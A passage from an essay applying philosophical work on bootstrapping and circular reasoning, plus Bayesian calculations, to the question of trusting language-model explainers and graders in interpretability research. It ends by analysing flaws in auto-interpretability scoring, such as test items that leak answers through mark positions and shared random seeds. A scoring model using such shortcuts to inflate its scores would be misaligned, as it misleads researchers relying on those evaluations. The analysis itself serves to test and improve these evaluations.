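Line 4 is like the father's conclusion about the red lights. Nina has ruled out that the label is too narrow without running "don't go" through the subject model, the test that would show whether it is. If she repeats lines 1 to 3 for 200 features and concludes that the explainer is reliable, she is bootstrapping.

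Roxanne uses each reading twice, so the reading always matches her belief about the tank. If Nina asks the explainer a second time, however, the new answer may not match the label. Comparing two runs can therefore expose some failures, but not a mistake that the explainer repeats.

A user's background knowledge matters. Suppose Nina has no evidence about how good the explainer is. A second user, Eric, knows that explainers make mistakes. He has read that a pipeline explained the feature for tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings", but he doesn't know how common such mistakes are. Philosophers who disagree about Roxanne also give different advice to Nina and Eric.

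### Trust needs prior evidence

Barnett thinks nothing is specially wrong with using a source to evaluate itself. In his view, Roxanne's mistake comes on the first day, when she believes the tank is full. He holds that a person is justified in trusting a source's reports only if they have prior justification for believing it is reliable, where "prior" refers to the order of support, not to time. Roxanne has no such justification, so her premises are unjustified, and therefore so is her conclusion.

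He argues for this by showing that her reasoning is hard to stop anywhere but at the beginning. Suppose she is justified in believing, on the first day, that the tank is full. She can see that the gauge reads "full", so it would be odd to say she should have no opinion on whether the reading is correct. If she is justified in believing that each of ten daily readings is correct, it is hard to deny that she is justified in believing the gauge made no errors in ten days. Small risks of error can add up, so an author may believe every sentence of a book and still expect it to contain a mistake, but ten readings of a good gauge are too few for this to matter. And if she believes the gauge made no errors, she can hardly remain neutral about whether it is reliable, since a gauge that picked at random from five possible readings would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries.

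Barnett extends the principle to cases that involve no new full belief. In one such case, Charles knows that his barometer is either reliable or perfect. He treats each reading as certain, and after a hundred days he concludes that the barometer has never been wrong and must be perfect. He had prior evidence that it was reliable, so the simple principle doesn't rule out his reasoning. Barnett answers that confidence in a reading shouldn't exceed the reliability one already has reason to expect of the source, as Charles's certainty did.

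He also distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification, in which a source reports directly on its own reliability. Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?", and the islander says yes. This is not quite as empty as Roxanne's procedure, because a fool might have said no. Keith DeRose made a similar point in defence of Descartes's use of reason to vindicate reason, arguing that using a faculty could have shown it to be unreliable. But a knave would also say yes. If Raymond thinks knaves as likely as knights, the answer gives him no reason to expect more accurate answers from this islander. A language model asked whether it explains features well is in the islander's position, and its developers may also have trained it to describe its abilities in a certain way.

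The main objection to Barnett's principle is that it seems to lead back to scepticism, since nobody has prior evidence that their own perception and reasoning are reliable. He replies that the principle applies to external sources, such as gauges and other people, and not to a person's own faculties. He only sketches his reasons for this distinction, so his reply does not fully answer the sceptic. But it is enough to settle the case of an explainer, which is clearly an external source.

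So Nina shouldn't believe even the first label just because the explainer produced it. Few users are as ignorant as she is, because most know something about how language models do on similar tasks. That knowledge supports their trust, and querying the explainer again adds no further support. Eric may be as confident in the labels as his evidence about explainers warrants. But if he counts each label as correct and then cites the perfect record as evidence that the explainer is reliable, he repeats Charles's mistake.

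### Beliefs that would survive their own falsity

Another possible explanation is that Roxanne would have concluded that her gauge was reliable even if it had been broken. Her belief fails the sensitivity condition central to Fred Dretske's and Robert Nozick's theories of knowledge, under which a person knows p only if they would not believe p if p were false.

Whether Roxanne's conclusion fails the condition depends on how the gauge would most likely have gone wrong. Alvin Goldman made this point about eyesight, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Random errors in vision would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs, which people would notice, but systematic errors would go unnoticed. A needle that jumped from empty to full and back within a mile would make Roxanne suspicious, but one that always read a quarter too high would not. Nina's comparison of two answers would likewise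 miss systematic errors.

Sensitivity rules out too much. Vogel argued that a good deal of inductive knowledge fails it. Someone who left an ice cube in the sun this morning knows by evening that it has melted, but they would still believe this if it somehow hadn't. In another of his cases, a friend, Omar, has new shoes. A person who knows this surely also knows that they aren't mistaken about it. But nobody regards their own present belief as false, so if they were mistaken, they would still think they weren't. According to *Roxanne Gas Gauge* (2024), Vogel used the Omar case against the strict form of reliabilism that includes a sensitivity condition, and the Roxanne case against a weaker form.

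Melchior's more modest proposal avoids these objections by requiring sensitivity for checking something but not for knowing it. The owner of the ice cube knows that it has melted but hasn't checked. Likewise, whatever Roxanne knows about the gauge, she has not checked it, because her procedure would have given the same result for a gauge that always read a quarter too high.

On this view, Nina and Eric are in the same position, because whether a procedure counts as a check depends on what it would have shown, not on what its user believes. Neither has checked for repeated errors. Eric is only better placed to realise this, because he has read about a kind of mistake that tends to repeat.

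### Investigations that cannot go badly

Titelbaum starts from the old idea that an investigation can't support a conclusion unless it could have undermined it. He asks what the investigator can foresee, which avoids disputes about how a gauge would have failed. An investigation of p, begun at one time and finished at a later one, is "no-lose" if:

1. at the start, p is not justified for the investigator;
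2. at the start, the investigator knows that not-p will not be justified for them at the end;
3. at the start, the investigator knows that if p is true, p will be justified for them at the end.

Titelbaum holds that a correct theory of justification won't allow such investigations, apart from odd cases involving things like memory loss. He gives the example of a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. The jester is a ladies' man, so all his stories are true. It would still be absurd for the king to conclude from them that the rumour is correct, because he knew beforehand that he would hear nothing against it. Roxanne is in the same position if she knows in advance that she will count every reading as accurate.

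Vogel had anticipated this kind of diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which people know that they are conscious can't give a negative result, yet there is nothing wrong with it. Titelbaum replies that this case does not meet his first condition, since anyone who can investigate whether they are conscious always has justification for believing that they are.

A more serious difficulty is that a test can easily escape the definition, since even a very small chance of bad news makes condition 2 false. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes someone who tests their own colour vision by judging the colour of each card in a series and counting every judgement as correct. The cards might have seemed to change colour as the person watched, which would have been evidence against their colour vision. So the test isn't strictly no-lose,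 and passing it provides a little evidence of reliability. But colour vision that always made red things look green would also pass.

Cohen gets round this by changing the hypothesis. Suppose the person wants to know whether their colour vision is reliable provided that it shows no such instability. The test can't check this, yet they could still bootstrap their way to a favourable answer. The same change works for Nina. She needs to know that stable answers are correct, but asking the explainer twice is a risky test only of whether its answers are stable. Nor does asking twice help Eric, who already knows that explainers make mistakes and wants to know whether they made one here.

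### Conclusions that feed back

Jonathan Weisberg locates the fault in the structure of the reasoning. Roughly, his No Feedback rule applies when someone infers an intermediate conclusion from some premises, then uses it to infer a final conclusion. The second inference is defeated if the premises don't support the final conclusion by themselves. Roxanne infers how much fuel was in the tank from a series of readings, then uses this to conclude that the readings were accurate. A list of readings is not evidence that a gauge is accurate, and using the readings to form beliefs about the tank doesn't change that.

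The rule is an attractive description of what happened, and it gives Vogel a way to locate the faulty step. But it may block too much. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that Weisberg has no good reason to reject all reasoning of this type, and that modest restrictions are enough. Cohen poses a dilemma about which steps the rule covers. If it covers deductive steps, then a person may believe that a card looks red and is red but may not conclude that its apparent colour matches its real one, which is a glaring failure of closure. If it covers only inductive steps, it misses equally bad reasoning that is purely deductive. Suppose a trustworthy oracle says that colour vision is reliable if it works a certain number of times in a row. The person looking at the cards can then deduce that their colour vision is reliable, which is no less absurd than reaching that conclusion by induction.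 Titelbaum gives a simpler example, in which Roxanne knows beforehand that her gauge is either always right or always wrong, so a single reading is enough for her to "discover" that it is always right.

Weisberg also argues that prior evidence of reliability doesn't remove the problem. Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, believes it, notes that the *Times* was right, and becomes very slightly more confident that the next sentence is true. She isn't entitled to even this small increase. Cohen agrees, but thinks that her prior knowledge explains why. Without opening the paper, Starla could have named its first sentence "Bill" and been confident that Bill was true, so she learns only what Bill says by reading it.

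This advice is useful to Eric. Suppose he has good evidence that nine in ten of the explainer's labels are correct. He can then be fairly confident that the next label is correct before he sees it. When he reads it, he learns what the label is, but he can't count it as further evidence of reliability, and the same is true of the next thousand labels. Nina has no such figure to start from, only labels and answers. Under Weisberg's rule, she can't treat these as facts about features and then use them as evidence of reliability.

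### Does the circle matter if nobody doubts the source?

Some philosophers think Roxanne's reasoning only looks bad. Peter Markie and James Pryor suggest that circular arguments have only the fault Alston conceded, which is that they can't persuade anyone who doubts the source. That fault doesn't show that people who use these arguments learn nothing from them. In *Easy knowledge* (2005), Markie accepts that there is basic knowledge and allows that it can provide inductive support when combined with people's knowledge of their own beliefs.

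Michael Bergmann argues that if someone believes their colour vision is unreliable, or has considered the question and suspended judgement, this doubt defeats the justification of their beliefs about colour. They can't restore that justification with an argument that relies on those beliefs. Bergmann does defend some circular reasoning when there is no such doubt.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to both proposals by pointing out that nobody doubts Roxanne's gauge, so she has no opponent to persuade and no doubts of her own to overcome. She doesn't know whether the gauge is reliable, and it still seems that she can't find out by reading it. This seems to refute the claim that circularity is only ever a failure of persuasion. Bergmann is right that an argument from the gauge can't remove doubts about it, but the example suggests that such an argument can't remove ignorance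 either.

Markie and Pryor could allow that Nina learns something from the explainer's record, though she couldn't use it to convince Eric. Bergmann's account may also permit her reasoning, as long as she never seriously asks whether the explainer is reliable. But she set out to answer that question, and if she suspends judgement while she does so, her doubt makes the argument useless. Eric is worse off from the start because he has no idea how often the explainer errs, and a reasonable person in his position would suspend judgement about its reliability. Knowing only that it sometimes errs wouldn't be enough to defeat everything it reports, since all sources sometimes err.

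Oddly, this means Nina might gain more from questioning the explainer than Eric does, only because she has read less. This may not be a fatal objection, because ignorance of a defeater often has this effect. Someone who hasn't heard that a clock is broken can be justified in believing the time it shows. But preserving that kind of justification would be a poor reason for a research team not to read about its explainer's mistakes.

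### Accepting the circle, or trusting without evidence

James Van Cleve accepts that Roxanne can learn by bootstrapping that her gauge is reliable, though he doesn't find this view attractive in itself. He argues that any theory strict enough to forbid bootstrapping also leads to scepticism, and that it is better to allow some easy knowledge than to have none.

*Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012) argues that recent attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge are inadequate. Even if Van Cleve is right about perception, his argument does little to support bootstrapping with a gauge, because a gauge isn't a basic source in Alston's sense. Van Cleve could answer that reliabilism treats all reliable processes alike, so if bootstrapping works for eyes, it must work for gauges. That follows from reliabilism, but someone who finds Roxanne's conclusion absurd will take it as a reason to look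 for a theory that treats eyes and gauges differently.

If Van Cleve is right, Nina can come to know that the explainer is reliable by asking it about its own labels, as long as it is reliable. If it isn't, she will go through the same steps and learn nothing, and she can't tell which case she is in. A reliabilist who includes Briesen's clause about defeaters would say that Eric lacks this knowledge if what he has read is enough to make him doubt the explainer's reliability.

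Crispin Wright tries to avoid both the circle and scepticism. He agrees that nobody can have justified perceptual beliefs without prior justification for taking perception to be reliable, but holds that people don't need evidence for this justification. They are entitled to take some things for granted, because inquiry would otherwise be impossible. Duncan Pritchard objects that this shows only that it is practical to assume that perception is reliable, not that the assumption is likely to be true. Another problem is that nothing Wright says seems to stop people who have the entitlement from using Alston's track-record argument to gain ordinary evidence as well.

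These objections matter less for a gauge because, as Titelbaum reads Wright, the entitlement covers only fundamental processes such as perception. Roxanne would therefore need evidence that her gauge is reliable. Nina and Eric would need evidence about the explainer for the same reason. They can keep investigating if they treat its labels as guesses until someone has tested them.

Cohen now holds a related view about perception, and his argument provides a test of which sources people may trust without evidence. Suppose that "it looks red, so it is red" is a good rule of reasoning. Then, before seeing any card, a person can suppose that it looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. They are therefore justified in expecting appearances to match real colours before they look at anything, and bootstrapping adds nothing to that justification. Cohen admits that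 this looks like a trick, since whether colours match appearances is a matter of fact, but he thinks that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to accept some conclusions of this kind.

If "the explainer labels the feature as active on F, so it is active on F" were also a good rule, Nina could reason in the same way before running the explainer. She would then be justified in expecting an unfamiliar model to label features correctly before seeing any of its labels. That is hard to believe of any model, so she probably needs evidence before using the rule.

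## When should agreement raise confidence in the explainer?

If Nina needs evidence before she trusts the explainer, it matters how much evidence each kind of agreement provides. This section uses probabilities because they can represent evidence that is real but weak. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of a real explainer.

### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule gives the change that a piece of evidence should make to a person's confidence in a hypothesis. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. If $R$ is the hypothesis that the explainer is reliable and $E$ is the result of a test, then

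$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(\text{not }R\mid E)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid \text{not }R)}.$$

The left side is the odds after the test that the explainer is reliable, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the explainer is reliable divided by its probability if the explainer is unreliable. Suppose Nina starts with even odds, and a reliable explainer always passes the test while an unreliable one passes half the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so her odds go from 1 to 2 and her confidence goes from 1/2 to 2/3.

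If the explainer would pass whether or not it is reliable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of passes changes the odds that it is reliable. This is true of Roxanne's readings if she must count each one as correct, and of Titelbaum's no-lose investigations. But a test can be hard to pass and still have a ratio of 1. Suppose a scorer rejects 40% of true labels and 40% of false ones because they are badly worded. Its approval is no evidence that a label is true.

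### Random and systematic error

Comparing an explainer's outputs can expose random errors but not systematic ones, which repeat. For example, suppose Nina initially assigns a probability of 0.5 that the explainer is reliable, 0.3 that it errs at random and 0.2 that it is systematically wrong.

She then runs consistency tests, in which she gives the explainer fresh excerpts for a feature it has already labelled. It passes if the new label means the same as the old one. A reliable explainer always passes, and so does a systematically wrong one. A randomly wrong explainer passes each test with probability 0.2, the same chance that Barnett's random gauge had of being right.

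Nina updates by multiplying each prior probability by the chance of a pass under that hypothesis, then dividing each product by the sum of the products. After one pass, the products are 0.5, 0.06 and 0.2, which sum to 0.76, so her confidence in reliability is 0.5/0.76, or about 0.66. Further tests give the following results.

| Illustrative probabilities | Reliable | Random error | Systematic error |
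|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After 1 consistency pass | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| After 2 passes | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| After 10 passes | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| After 10 passes and 1 test with a known answer | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Most of the gain in confidence comes from the first two passes. The likelihood ratio for reliability is about 1.9 on the first pass, 1.2 on the second and 1.05 on the third, and it keeps falling towards 1. Passes raise confidence by ruling out random error. Once that is ruled out, the explainer is either reliable or systematically wrong, and it would be equally likely to pass in both cases. The probability of systematic error therefore rises too, from 0.20 to 0.29.

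However many tests Nina runs, her confidence cannot exceed

$$\frac{P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{reliable})+P(\text{systematic})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.2}\approx 0.71.$$

So the ceiling depends only on the ratio of her prior probability of reliability to her prior probability of systematic error. If she had given systematic error 0.4 and random error 0.1, she could have reached only 0.56. A pessimist who gives reliability 0.05, systematic error 0.02 and random error 0.93 also ends up at 0.71. Consistency tests are very informative for the pessimist, who was nearly certain beforehand that any fault would show up as inconsistency.

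The ceiling may be lower, because a reliable explainer might sometimes describe a feature differently when given new excerpts, as one did when given a wider sample that included Buffy. A systematically wrong explainer might repeat a stock phrase every time. If reliable explainers pass with probability 0.95 and systematically wrong ones always pass, Nina's confidence peaks at about 0.68 after two passes, and further passes lower it, to about 0.60 after ten.

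Unlike a consistency test, a test with an independently known answer can detect systematic error. Suppose Nina knows from the subject model's activations what a feature responds to, and a systematically wrong explainer has only a 0.2 chance of labelling it correctly. One pass raises her confidence in the explainer from 0.71 to 0.93. If she had skipped the consistency tests, and random explainers also had a 0.2 chance of passing, one pass would have raised it from 0.50 to 0.83, more than any number of consistency tests could.

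The figure of 0.2 depends on the choice of features. An explainer that is bad at explaining spelling features will do well if all the known answers are about topics. If it has a 0.9 chance of passing such a test, a pass raises Nina's confidence only from 0.71 to 0.74. A second test also provides weaker evidence if it uses the same kind of feature as the first, since an explainer whose error the first test missed will probably pass again.

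Nina could also ask the explainer whether it is reliable, as Raymond asked the islander. Barnett calculates that if a source is either always right or guessing, with equal probability, a "yes" raises the probability that it is always right from 1/2 to 2/3. If the source could also be always wrong, and the three possibilities are equally likely, the probabilities of always right and always wrong both rise from 1/3 to 2/5. The source's expected reliability, which Barnett defines as the average chance of a correct answer weighted by the probability of each possibility, stays at 1/2 in this second case.

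### Is random error the right alternative?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists part of Alvin Goldman's *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) as a Bayesian defence of epistemic circularity. Goldman argues that random errors in vision would have come to light. Applying this argument to Nina's case amounts to giving systematic error a probability of zero. If she starts with even odds between reliability and random error, three passed consistency checks raise her probability of reliability to 0.99.

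Goldman is right that evidence from a source can bear on its own reliability. But that evidence comes from agreement among outputs that might have disagreed, and counting each output as correct adds nothing to it. The probability of systematic error is hard to estimate for human vision, but such error is quite likely in a language model, because the same trained network produces every label and whatever makes it miss one spelling pattern will probably make it miss others.

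Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, reach a result about scientific instruments much like Goldman's. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with fixed probability $a$ whatever the facts are. Scientists use the instrument to check a consequence of a hypothesis without knowing which kind they have.

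In one of their examples, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. The consequence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and $a$ is 0.2. Two positive reports about the consequence raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80. They also raise the probability that the instrument is reliable from 0.2 to about 0.76, without any outside check, because a randomizer that seldom gives positive reports would be unlikely to give two in a row.

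Two separate instruments of the same quality would have raised the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.77. Two reports from one instrument do better here because they give more evidence about whether that instrument is a randomizer. This is surprising, since scientists usually prefer independent evidence. Bovens and Hartmann prove that one instrument does better than two whenever $(1-a)(1-r)$ is greater than 1/2, where $r$ is the prior probability that an instrument is reliable. That seems to favour asking one explainer twice over asking two explainers once each.

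Agreement raises confidence in the explainer only if an unreliable explainer is a randomizer. Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* criticises the model for this assumption. Osimani and Landes's *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* describes Claveau's alternative, in which a biased source always gives positive reports. If an unreliable instrument in the example above were biased in this way, the first positive report would lower the probability that the instrument is reliable from 0.2 to 0.11, and the second would not change it. Osimani and Landes study a milder bias, under which a source leans towards positive reports but sometimes gives negative ones. They conclude that we can't judge the value of consistent reports without assumptions about how the source goes wrong.

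A language model could easily be biased toward approving labels. If it answers "yes" to nearly every question about whether a label fits some excerpts, we should expect a long run of approvals whether or not the labels are accurate.

### A second grader with the same errors

The obvious remedy is to bring in another model. Suppose Nina's confidence in the explainer is 0.71 after her ten consistency tests. She gives the labels to a second language model, which always approves the labels of a reliable explainer. If the explainer is systematically wrong, there is a 0.9 chance that the second model shares its error and approves everything, perhaps because the two models had similar training. If it doesn't share the error, it approves each wrong label with probability 0.2.

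A systematically wrong explainer therefore has a $0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.92$ chance of getting its first label approved. That approval raises Nina's confidence from 0.714 to 0.731. Further approvals can't raise it above 0.735, because they can't rule out the possibility that the explainer and grader are both wrong in the same way. They can only rule out the possibility that the explainer is wrong and the grader isn't, which was small to begin with. If Nina had been certain that the grader wouldn't share the explainer's errors, one approval would have raised her confidence to 0.93.

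Even if a grader is right about 95% of features, its approval is little evidence that the explainer is reliable if both make their mistakes on the same features. Its rejections may still be useful. In this simple model, the grader never rejects a reliable explainer's labels, so a single rejection would show that the explainer is unreliable. Under more realistic assumptions, a rejection would still be evidence against the explainer. A team could therefore reasonably use a second grader to find bad labels without becoming much more confident in the labels it approves.

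Bovens and Hartmann show that agreement with a doubtful second source can even lower confidence in the first. They start from calibration, in which scientists test an instrument on cases where they know the answer. An archaeologist might test a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. Without such objects, the archaeologist can only compare the technique with another that may itself be unreliable.

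Bovens and Hartmann's formula applies easily to an explainer that has to judge whether a feature is active on a passage. Suppose the feature is active on one passage in ten, an unreliable model is a randomizer that outputs "yes" half the time regardless, and the second model has a 0.2 chance of being reliable. Both models are then 3.5 times as likely to output "yes" for a passage if the explainer is a randomizer as if it is reliable. A reliable explainer would seldom output "yes" because the feature is seldom active, while two randomizers often do so together. Agreement lowers confidence in the explainer here even though Bovens and Hartmann assume that the two instruments' errors are independent. They don't consider partly shared errors, which are usual when one language model grades another.

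### White's objection to trust without prior evidence

Nina might object that she doesn't need to start with probabilities for different kinds of error, and can just believe the label if she has no reason to doubt it. James Pryor's view of perception, which he calls dogmatism, allows this in much the same way as Alston's does. On Pryor's view, if it looks to someone as if there is a hand in front of them, they have some justification for believing that there is one.

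White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that dogmatism conflicts with the way evidence affects probabilities. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, note that the objection also applies to some reliabilists. White's example is a fake hand, such as a perfect plastic replica. A fake hand would look like a hand, so when someone seems to see a hand, the experience makes a fake hand more probable, as it does a real one. The person therefore can't use the experience to rule out a fake.

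The same argument applies to Nina's label, "active only on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". Let $M$ be the possibility that the feature is active on all negated commands but the explainer still gives it this label.

1. If $M$ is true, Nina will see this label. So seeing it can't make $M$ less probable, and will make it more probable unless she was already certain about the label or about $M$.
2. So after seeing the label she can't be more confident that $M$ is false than she was before.
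3. If the label is correct, $M$ is false. So she can't be more confident that the label is correct than that $M$ is false.
4. So her confidence in the label, once she has seen it, can't exceed her earlier confidence that $M$ is false.

Suppose that before running the explainer, Nina thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she will see this label and it will be correct, a 0.1 chance of $M$, and a 0.6 chance that she will see some other label. When this label appears, the probability that it is correct becomes 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and the probability of $M$ becomes 0.25. Her confidence that $M$ is false has fallen from 0.9 to 0.75. Seeing the label should therefore have made her more worried that it was too narrow, even though she earlier deduced from it that it wasn't.

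White concludes that an appearance justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for rejecting the alternatives that would produce the same appearance. This requirement is demanding for perception, and it raises the threat of scepticism again.

### Is the evidence the report or what it reports?

White assumes that a person who sees a hand learns only that there appears to be a hand. Miller rejects this assumption in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*. Bayesian rules prescribe how a change of confidence in one proposition should spread to others, but not which proposition an experience should affect first. A dogmatist can hold that the person also learns that there is a hand. This rules out a fake hand, so earlier doubts about fakes no longer limit the person's confidence.

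White anticipated this reply and pointed out that the person surely also learns how things look. Miller agrees, but answers that learning both facts together still excludes the fake. Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, defends Pryor similarly, arguing that having an experience and believing that one has it can differ in evidential force, and that White treats them as equivalent.

Miller's reply has a cost. On the standard rule, learning something means becoming certain of it, and ordinary evidence can't later lower that certainty. But someone who thinks they see a hand should be able to change their mind on hearing that the room is full of replicas. Miller therefore prefers a rule due to Richard Jeffrey, on which an experience may raise confidence in a proposition to any level below certainty. If $C$ is the claim that the explainer's label is correct, Nina's new confidence in its reliability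 would be

$$P_{\text{new}}(R)=P(R\mid C)\,P_{\text{new}}(C)+P(R\mid \text{not }C)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not }C).$$

This greatly changes the earlier calculation. Suppose Nina has the same starting probabilities, reliable explainers label every feature correctly, and both kinds of unreliable explainer are right one time in five. Before she sees a label, the probability that it will be correct is $0.5+0.3\times0.2+0.2\times0.2=0.6$, which is the explainer's expected reliability in Barnett's sense. If the label is correct, the probability that the explainer is reliable is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. If the label is incorrect, that probability is 0.

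Now suppose Nina reads the label and believes she has learned what the feature responds to. She becomes certain that the label is correct, and her confidence in the explainer rises from 0.50 to 0.83, as it would if the explainer had passed a test with a known answer. After ten labels she is almost certain that the explainer is reliable, and her confidence is no longer capped at 0.71, though she hasn't tested anything. Jeffrey's rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If she raises her confidence in the label only to 0.95, her confidence in the explainer still rises to 0.79, whatever the label is.

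Her confidence in the explainer stays at 0.50 only if her confidence in the label stays at 0.6. Barnett's principle sets that level when there is no special reason to expect or doubt that particular report.

Miller's reply may still be right about perception, but dogmatists have no reason to extend it to explainers. Moretti gives the example of a laptop whose battery indicator reads 0%. The user can see the reading, but can't literally see that the battery is flat. Their justification for believing it is flat depends partly on what they are justified in believing about the indicator. A label is like that reading. Nina sees the words, but what she can justifiably conclude from them about the feature depends on what she has reason to believe about the explainer.

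White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) calls this attitude treating a person as a thermometer, which means using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. White finds it hard to say whether people should treat themselves this way, because they would then need some prior reason to trust their own convictions over anyone else's. This difficulty doesn't arise for an explainer, which Nina can only treat as a thermometer. When she runs it, she learns only that it produced a certain label, so the ceiling of 0.71 stands. If she wants her evidence to include a fact about the feature itself, she has to run "don't go" through the subject model and look at the activations.

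## Is grading an explanation against recorded activations circular?

The explain-and-score loop does something close to this for every feature. Nina compared a label with another answer from the same explainer, whereas the loop compares predictions made from the label with the feature's recorded activations.

### Why the loop is not Roxanne's

Written out as an argument for the explainer's reliability, the loop looks like this:

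1. The explainer labelled a feature "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'".
2. Using this label, the scorer predicted where the feature would be active in some new texts.
3. The predictions match the activations recorded from the subject model.
4. So the label is a good guide to where this feature is active.
5. The same is true of most labels in a random sample.
6. So the explainer's labels are mostly good guides to where features are active.

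Roxanne got her premise that the tank was full from the gauge, but line 3 comes from software that records numbers inside the subject model, and Nina could believe it even if she thought the explainer worthless. She doesn't have to trust the explainer to accept any of the premises, so the argument is not epistemically circular on Lynch and Silva's definition.

She doesn't have to trust the scorer either, because line 2 is only a record of what the scorer predicted, not evidence that the prediction was right. An incompetent scorer will usually make good labels look bad, which is a reason to distrust low scores rather than high ones. Even an error that both models share tends to lower the score. If both take the feature for tokens ending in "u" to be about "short substrings", the scorer will predict activity on short substrings of every kind, and the recorded activations won't match. A second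 model asked only whether the label looked right would probably have approved it.

The loop can also produce low scores. In its first large trial, OpenAI's 2023 project, more than 1,000 of GPT-4's 307,200 explanations scored 0.8 or more, but the "vast majority" scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer, even on a test set that included the passages where each neuron was most active. These are old results about single neurons, which seldom have a short description. Still, nobody could have known in advance that the explainer would pass, so this was not one of Titelbaum's no-lose investigations.

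A high score is evidence that the label is informative because the scorer hasn't seen the activations. If its predictions match them, and the label was its only source of information about them, the label must contain that information. The argument fails when the scorer has another source, as it has had in several widely used pipelines.

### Test items that give away the answer

Chen examined 1,001 runs of fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The runs were stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The pipeline had cut the active passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest activation was on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. Chen tried the rule "answer yes if the ninth token has a mark", which ignores the label. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models that had scored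 the same items and were shown the label averaged 0.838.

The rule's exact score is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks on inactive passages fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. But a second rule only counts the marks, so it doesn't depend on their positions in the inactive passages. It scored 0.969, because inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

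Chen also gives a limit on what any rule of this kind can achieve. Take any set of mark patterns, and compare the share of active passages whose marks belong to that set with the share of inactive passages whose marks do. The largest gap for any set is the total variation distance, TV. A rule that looks only at the marks then has balanced accuracy

$$\mathrm{BA}\le\tfrac12\,(1+\mathrm{TV}).$$

The gap can be large, as it is in delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring program. By default, delphi marks the same position in every inactive passage but marks that position in only 4.3% of active passages. The rule "answer yes if that position has no mark" therefore classifies 95.7% of active passages and all inactive ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.98. If the marks followed the same pattern in both kinds of passage, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score exactly 0.5. Chen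 shows how to construct items with matching patterns but did not build any.

Delphi also drew the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature. An explainer could therefore score higher by describing its examples closely instead of finding the pattern behind them.

Simulation scores can be misleading for a different reason. A simulation score pools tokens from many passages, and Chen splits it into two parts:

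$$r=\eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b+r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} .$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' average recorded activations and their average predicted ones, and $r_w$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each passage's average. The quantity $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in recorded activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token in a passage the same value has $\hat\eta=1$ and scores $r_b\,\eta$, which is at most $\eta$.

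On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160. Someone who knew how active the neuron was in each passage, but not which words activated it, could therefore have outscored GPT-4. Part of that knowledge was available from the files, which list the five passages with the strongest activations first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages, without locating any of the activating words, scores 0.227. Chen found this rule only after looking at the data, and GPT-4 can't have used it because it did not see the order.

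None of this proves that the scorers took the shortcuts. In the fuzzing runs, only 16 items per scorer could show whether it was following the ninth-token mark, and on those the scorers rarely followed it. The scorers tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, which could mean that they used the count or only that those features had clearer patterns. Chen also tested one scorer on 49 features and did not find that the cropping changed which features scored highest.

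The uncertainty about shortcuts still matters to Nina because she might compare a score of 0.838 with 0.5, the result of guessing. That comparison assumes that a scorer with a useless label could only guess, but on these items shortcuts could have let it do much better. By trusting the test, Nina could credit the explainer for accuracy that came from the shortcuts.

### Swapping the labels

A direct test of whether the label matters is to give the scorer a different feature's label and change nothing else. If the score stays high, the scorer got its information from something other than the label.

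Chen did this on passages without the position cue. For each of 49 features, the test set had about ten stretches of ordinary web text, up to 64 tokens long. Half contained an activation at a randomly chosen position, and half came from anywhere in the corpus. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. Its simulation score averaged 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from telling tokens apart within a passage, so Jev did more than pick out the active passages. Predicting activity at the same fixed position for all features scored at most 0.015.

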